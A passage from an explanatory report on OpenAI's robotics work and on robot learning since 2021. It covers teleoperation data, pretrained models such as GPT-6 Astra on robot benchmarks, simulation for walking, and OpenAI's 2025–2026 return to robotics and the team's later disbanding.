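The 14 robotics researchers whose names appear on none of the three papers are harder to trace. Some may have left OpenAI, possibly well before October 2020, and others may have moved to image models or to product work that didn't lead to papers. The three papers are a small part of what OpenAI published in those years, so 11 is the minimum number who moved to language models.

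### What they took with them

McGrew gave the most specific account of what carried over, saying that the robot hand helped shape the GPT models through training at large scale on varied data. But he also said that the robotics team got its belief in scale from the Dota 2 project, and that the basic method of the GPT models came from Alec Radford, who was experimenting with language while the other two projects were under way. McGrew made a more modest claim to Sequoia Capital, saying that "some of the ideas" from robotics had later played into language models.

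The robotic hand mainly demonstrated that variety in training helps. The robotics researchers had to create that variety in simulation, whereas internet text is already varied because millions of people wrote it about different things. The lesson was therefore much easier to apply to language than to robots, which may be one reason it is easier to see in the GPT models than in anything the robotics team built.

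Weng remembered people from simulation, computer vision and hardware working very closely together, and said the project had taught her that persistence could "make the impossible possible". She did not name any technique that she had carried over from robotics to her work on language models. McGrew thought that crediting everyone had been an important part of OpenAI's culture because it let people collaborate without competing to be first author on a paper.

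Weng and McGrew both stayed interested in robots. In a 2022 interview with OpenAI, Weng gave three hopes for the future of AI, one of which was that AGI would understand the physical world and interact with it safely. In 2025, McGrew told Sequoia Capital that he was very interested in robotics and that it was a good time to start a robotics company.

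## Has robot learning since 2021 borne out the explanation?

Robot learning since 2021 has largely borne out Zaremba's explanation. Robots now fold laundry and pack boxes after being trained roughly as he recommended that year, using recordings of people's movements and models pre-trained on other data. Video has helped less than he expected, and simulation has worked better for walking than he thought at the time.

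At the end of the Gradient Dissent interview, Biewald asked Zaremba what a robotics company would have to solve. Zaremba said he would look for a big market in which the robot's movements were fairly simple. He would then hire plenty of people to steer robots remotely, which is called teleoperation, and record a million trajectories for a model to imitate. Imitation is a form of supervised learning, in which every training example includes the right answer. Zaremba thought people avoided it because they found reinforcement learning more exciting. In another interview that summer, he put the budget for recordings at about $10 million. The alternative was to wait for video models as powerful as the text models of 2021.

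### Recording people at work

Robotics still has no public stock of data comparable to text. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) cites an estimate of 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of good, accessible text, about a thousand times what OpenAI used for GPT-3. Teleoperation produces data slowly because every hour of recording requires a robot and a person. The operator often can't feel what the robot is touching, and as Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

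Some companies have collected a lot of data anyway. The robotics company Generalist announced its GEN-0 model in November 2025. The model was trained on 270,000 hours of real physical interaction, according to the profile *Generalist GEN-0*. If a trajectory lasts a minute, that is about 16 times as much data as Zaremba's million trajectories, which would come to less than 17,000 hours.

Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* compared models pre-trained on different amounts of data and found that those with more pre-training succeeded more often on average. Researchers gave each model 5.6 hours of recordings of particular tasks and then tested it on real robots. Different people had collected the pre-training data and the task recordings in different places, so a model could not succeed by remembering the test environment. The best results, up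 to 99% success in some cases, also required ample recordings of the task itself.

Generalist's *GEN-1* reports that the next model averaged 99% on tasks where earlier models managed 64%, and worked about three times as fast as the previous best. The model needed only an hour of robot data for each result. The investment research site Sacra puts GEN-1's pre-training at more than half a million hours, collected partly from robots and partly from devices that people wore during everyday activities. Using wearable devices departs from Zaremba's plan, but his $10 million budget would not have covered half a million hours on robots. It comes to $20 an hour, which would barely pay an operator, let alone buy a robot.

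Physical Intelligence, a company co-founded by the Berkeley roboticist Sergey Levine, has made more progress on transferring skills between robots. *π0.7* (2026) describes its April 2026 model, which performs as well on a range of dexterous tasks as models tuned for those tasks alone. The model also folded T-shirts with a two-armed industrial robot, although nobody had recorded any folding with that robot. It succeeded 80% of the time, which the company says matches experienced teleoperators on their first try with the robot, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. OpenAI's robotics team had hoped to get this kind of generalisation from varied simulations.

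Companies reported all these figures themselves, on tasks they chose. Results are much lower on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 tasks. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the scores of 40 robot models as of September 2026. The best, DM0.5, had an average success rate of 19.3%, and Physical Intelligence's older π0.5 had one of 6.9%. Recorded data has made robots reliable at some tasks, but they are a long way from doing whatever someone asks.

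In a 2025 interview with Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Levine estimated that his company had between a hundredth and a tenth as much data as developers use to train models on images and text together. Patel asked why the company didn't hire 100 times as many operators. Levine answered that recording more tasks in the same way would teach the robots more tasks, but the company did not yet know which data would make them faster, more robust and better at handling unusual situations.

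Reinforcement learning has returned as a step after pre-training, which is where Zaremba placed it. Levine said that a system learning from its own experience takes far too long unless it already knows something about the task. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence used reinforcement learning to raise the success rate and speed of a model that already had general robot skills. People still correct the robots in use. Physical Intelligence quoted one of its partners, which reported better results with each new model but still had a "remote intervention team".

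### Knowledge from text, images and video

McGrew told Sequoia Capital in 2025 that his OpenAI team had spent years on one Rubik's Cube, while a company like Physical Intelligence could in months solve problems as varied as folding laundry and packing egg crates. He said this was possible only because such companies build on existing frontier models. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of pre-training, because Physical Intelligence's robots use simple grippers, while OpenAI had deliberately chosen a five-fingered hand and a very hard task.

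Still, pre-training is plainly part of how the new robots work. Patel pointed out in the interview that Levine's company built its model on Gemma, a language model Google had released openly. Levine described the result as a vision-language model, which processes images and text, with an added component that produces movements. The original model can already recognise a cup and describe what a sink is for, so the company doesn't have to use robot recordings to train those abilities.

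Instructions can matter as much as the recordings. In BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain*, a Physical Intelligence researcher described an early experiment with an air fryer in which the robot's success rate rose from 5% to 95% after the team spent about half an hour improving the instructions.

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues found that a general-purpose model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could control robots without any robot-specific tuning. They gave it three camera views and the positions of two robot arms. Astra chose where each gripper should go, ordinary software calculated the joint movements, and Astra then chose again based on the result. It succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 simulated trials, more than any of the 40 robot models it was compared with. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9% with the same set-up.

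The average hides a large difference in what Astra and the best robot model were good at:

| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Open-ended | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

Without the open-ended tasks, DM0.5 would be ahead by 23.7% to 20.4%. Astra aligned blocks correctly in half of its attempts, while no robot model did so once. But Astra never inserted test tubes into a rack, which DM0.5 did 59% of the time. Unlike the robot models, Astra also received a written description of each task and its scoring stages. The results suggest that general pre-training can replace much of the robot data needed to understand a task, but little of the data needed for precise movement.

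Astra has a clearer lead on another simulated benchmark, RoboLab-120. *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (宋, 2026) cites an Nvidia study in which Astra scored 74.8%, against 51% for specialised robot models. Astra needed OpenAI's coding tool Codex to reach that score, and scored 66.3% when it generated the actions directly.

General models can also control robots by writing code, the field Zaremba moved to after robotics. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that write a program for a robot, inspect images from before and after each movement, and repair the program when it fails. On benchmarks that vary the task, reported success rates for such agents are well above those of models trained on demonstrations. In one system, adding tools for this process and a library of earlier solutions together raised the success rate from 14% to 62%.

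Video has contributed less. Some robot models predict the next images along with the next movements, an approach close to what Zaremba had in mind. OpenWAM-α, which appears from its name to be one of them, came fourth among the robot models on RoboDojo, with 11.9%. Zaremba had worried mainly about the computing power video requires, but Levine described a more basic difficulty. A model predicting a street scene could focus on the clouds, the water or the pedestrians, and nothing in the video indicates which of them matters, whereas in a text people have already chosen what to mention. Levine hoped that a robot with a job to do would learn which parts of a video to focus on.

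### Running large models in real time

Zaremba had also worried that the necessary models would be too large to control a robot in real time. Engineers have partly overcome this problem. By Patel's figures, Physical Intelligence's 2025 model had a couple of billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), about a hundredth as many as GPT-3, and took around 100 milliseconds to respond. To hide the delay, the company has the model produce a short run of movements and work out the next run while the robot carries out the current one.

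Another solution is to divide the work between two networks. In Helix, a system from the robot maker Figure, a slow vision-language model interprets the situation and passes the result to a faster network that updates the robot's actions 200 times a second. Levine expected future robots to do some of their processing on remote computers and to fall back on simpler reactions when the connection was poor. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began offering models that run in the cloud and control customers' robots.

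The largest models are still too slow for some tasks. Astra missed objects on a moving conveyor belt in the RoboDojo tests. One remedy is for the model to write a small program that reacts for it, as Astra did unprompted while controlling a robot that pressed lift buttons in *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026). Safe, efficient and reliable movement also remained an unsolved problem in the tests on real robots in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026).

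### What simulation turned out to be good for

Walking is the best evidence that Zaremba underestimated simulation. On Gradient Dissent, he said that people had made humanoids walk in simulation for years but "none of it works in reality". Engineers now routinely train four-legged and humanoid robots with reinforcement learning in randomised simulations, and the robots then walk in the real world. This is essentially the method OpenAI used for the hand.

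Training in simulation has also become cheap. Li and colleagues report that a full run of Eurekaverse, a 2024 system in which a language model designs obstacle courses for a simulated four-legged robot, costs about $15 in model fees and takes 24 hours on eight graphics processors. OpenAI had trained its robot hand for several months on 64 graphics processors.

Walking suits simulation because the simulator mainly has to represent the robot's own body and the ground. A household robot handles thousands of objects, some of them soft or slippery, and someone has to model how each one behaves. Success with walking therefore doesn't show that OpenAI could have reached general manipulation the same way, though it does show that training in simulation had more potential than the team's closure might suggest.

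Researchers disagree about how much robots can learn from simulation. Levine argued that practice in a simulator can't give a system new information about the world, though a model that already understands the real world can make better use of simulated practice. Two of his colleagues at Physical Intelligence, interviewed in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, also said that reinforcement learning needs real robot experience. Nvidia is more optimistic about virtual worlds and has trained a model for agents in video games, partly with robots in mind. Both companies have a commercial interest in their positions, since Physical Intelligence sells models built on real-world data and Nvidia sells the processors that run simulations.

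Another problem with real-world practice is that someone or something has to judge whether each attempt succeeded. Li and colleagues cite a test of 13 automatic judges in which the best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5. Levine still thought in 2025 that robots might run a household on their own in about five years. He expected progress to speed up once robots were useful enough for people to deploy, because their ordinary work would then produce data.

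### OpenAI's return to robotics

According to Shao's *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (2026), OpenAI rebuilt a robotics team in 2024 and announced a partnership with Figure. The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots* dates the start of the rebuilding to January 2025. The partnership ended in February 2025, when Figure decided to develop its own AI.

This time, OpenAI paid people to collect data. 凤凰网科技's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026), citing a Business Insider investigation, says that OpenAI began setting up a laboratory in San Francisco in February 2025. By January 2026, the laboratory had about 100 data collectors working in three shifts, and OpenAI was planning a second site. If each collector recorded for 1,500 hours a year, the laboratory would produce 150,000 hours of data a year and need more than three years to match GEN-1's training data.

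OpenAI's job listings supported the same conclusion. In September 2026, the company listed 27 robotics openings, up from 11 in May. Cross's *OpenAI Offers Robotics Engineers Base Salaries Up to $500K* (2026) reported that the best-paid job was building data infrastructure for robot training. 虎嗅's *OpenAI 重新造机器人* (2026) found openings for people to manage continuous, large-scale data collection on real robots. It also found plans for a fast controller beneath the large model, so OpenAI did not expect the large model to drive the motors directly.

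The new team also had close links to video research. The Decoder reported that it grew out of Aditya Ramesh's world simulation programme, which had absorbed the staff of OpenAI's video generator, Sora, after the company shut down the app. OpenAI was therefore pursuing both routes Zaremba had described in 2021.

Altman then told TIME, in an interview dated 26 August 2026, that OpenAI would "definitely" make humanoids, according to Mossalgue's *Altman says OpenAI will build humanoids, opening a path beyond software*. Humanoid.guide's *OpenAI confirms it will build its own humanoid robot* quotes him as adding that there would be "other form factors as well". OpenAI had disclosed no prototype or delivery date, though Altman hoped to give a public demonstration in 2027.

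In November 2026, OpenAI disbanded its stand-alone robotics team for the second time. It told Shao that the researchers had joined the main research group under chief research officer Mark Chen, while the applied robotics and hardware teams had moved to a larger division under president Greg Brockman. A spokesperson said the change was meant to speed up robotics work. At the start of the year, the company's researchers had assumed that building on models such as Sora was the best approach, but they had since found that they could apply Astra and other general models to robots directly. Engineer David Schnurr said OpenAI still had 15 robotics openings (钟, 2026, *OpenAI组织调整，解散机器人团队*).

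Money may have played a part here too. Shao noted that OpenAI had reportedly lost $10.9 billion in its latest quarter and was preparing for a possible stock market listing, and that Altman had told staff to abandon "side quests". There are also doubts about the technical argument. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*, reports MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake's point that companies working on factory floors collect data about particular sites that general datasets can't reproduce.

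OpenAI's data laboratory supports Zaremba's diagnosis, because the company paid to collect the data he had said was missing. But it also suggests that the shortage was partly OpenAI's choice, since teleoperation already existed in 2020 and the company could have hired 100 people to record trajectories then. Those recordings would have been less useful, because there were no strong vision-language models to train on them.

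The return also makes it easier to believe Altman's claim that OpenAI had only put robotics "on hold". It doesn't confirm that anyone planned to come back, because better language and vision models after 2020 would have given OpenAI a good reason to restart the work even if its leaders had meant to quit for good.
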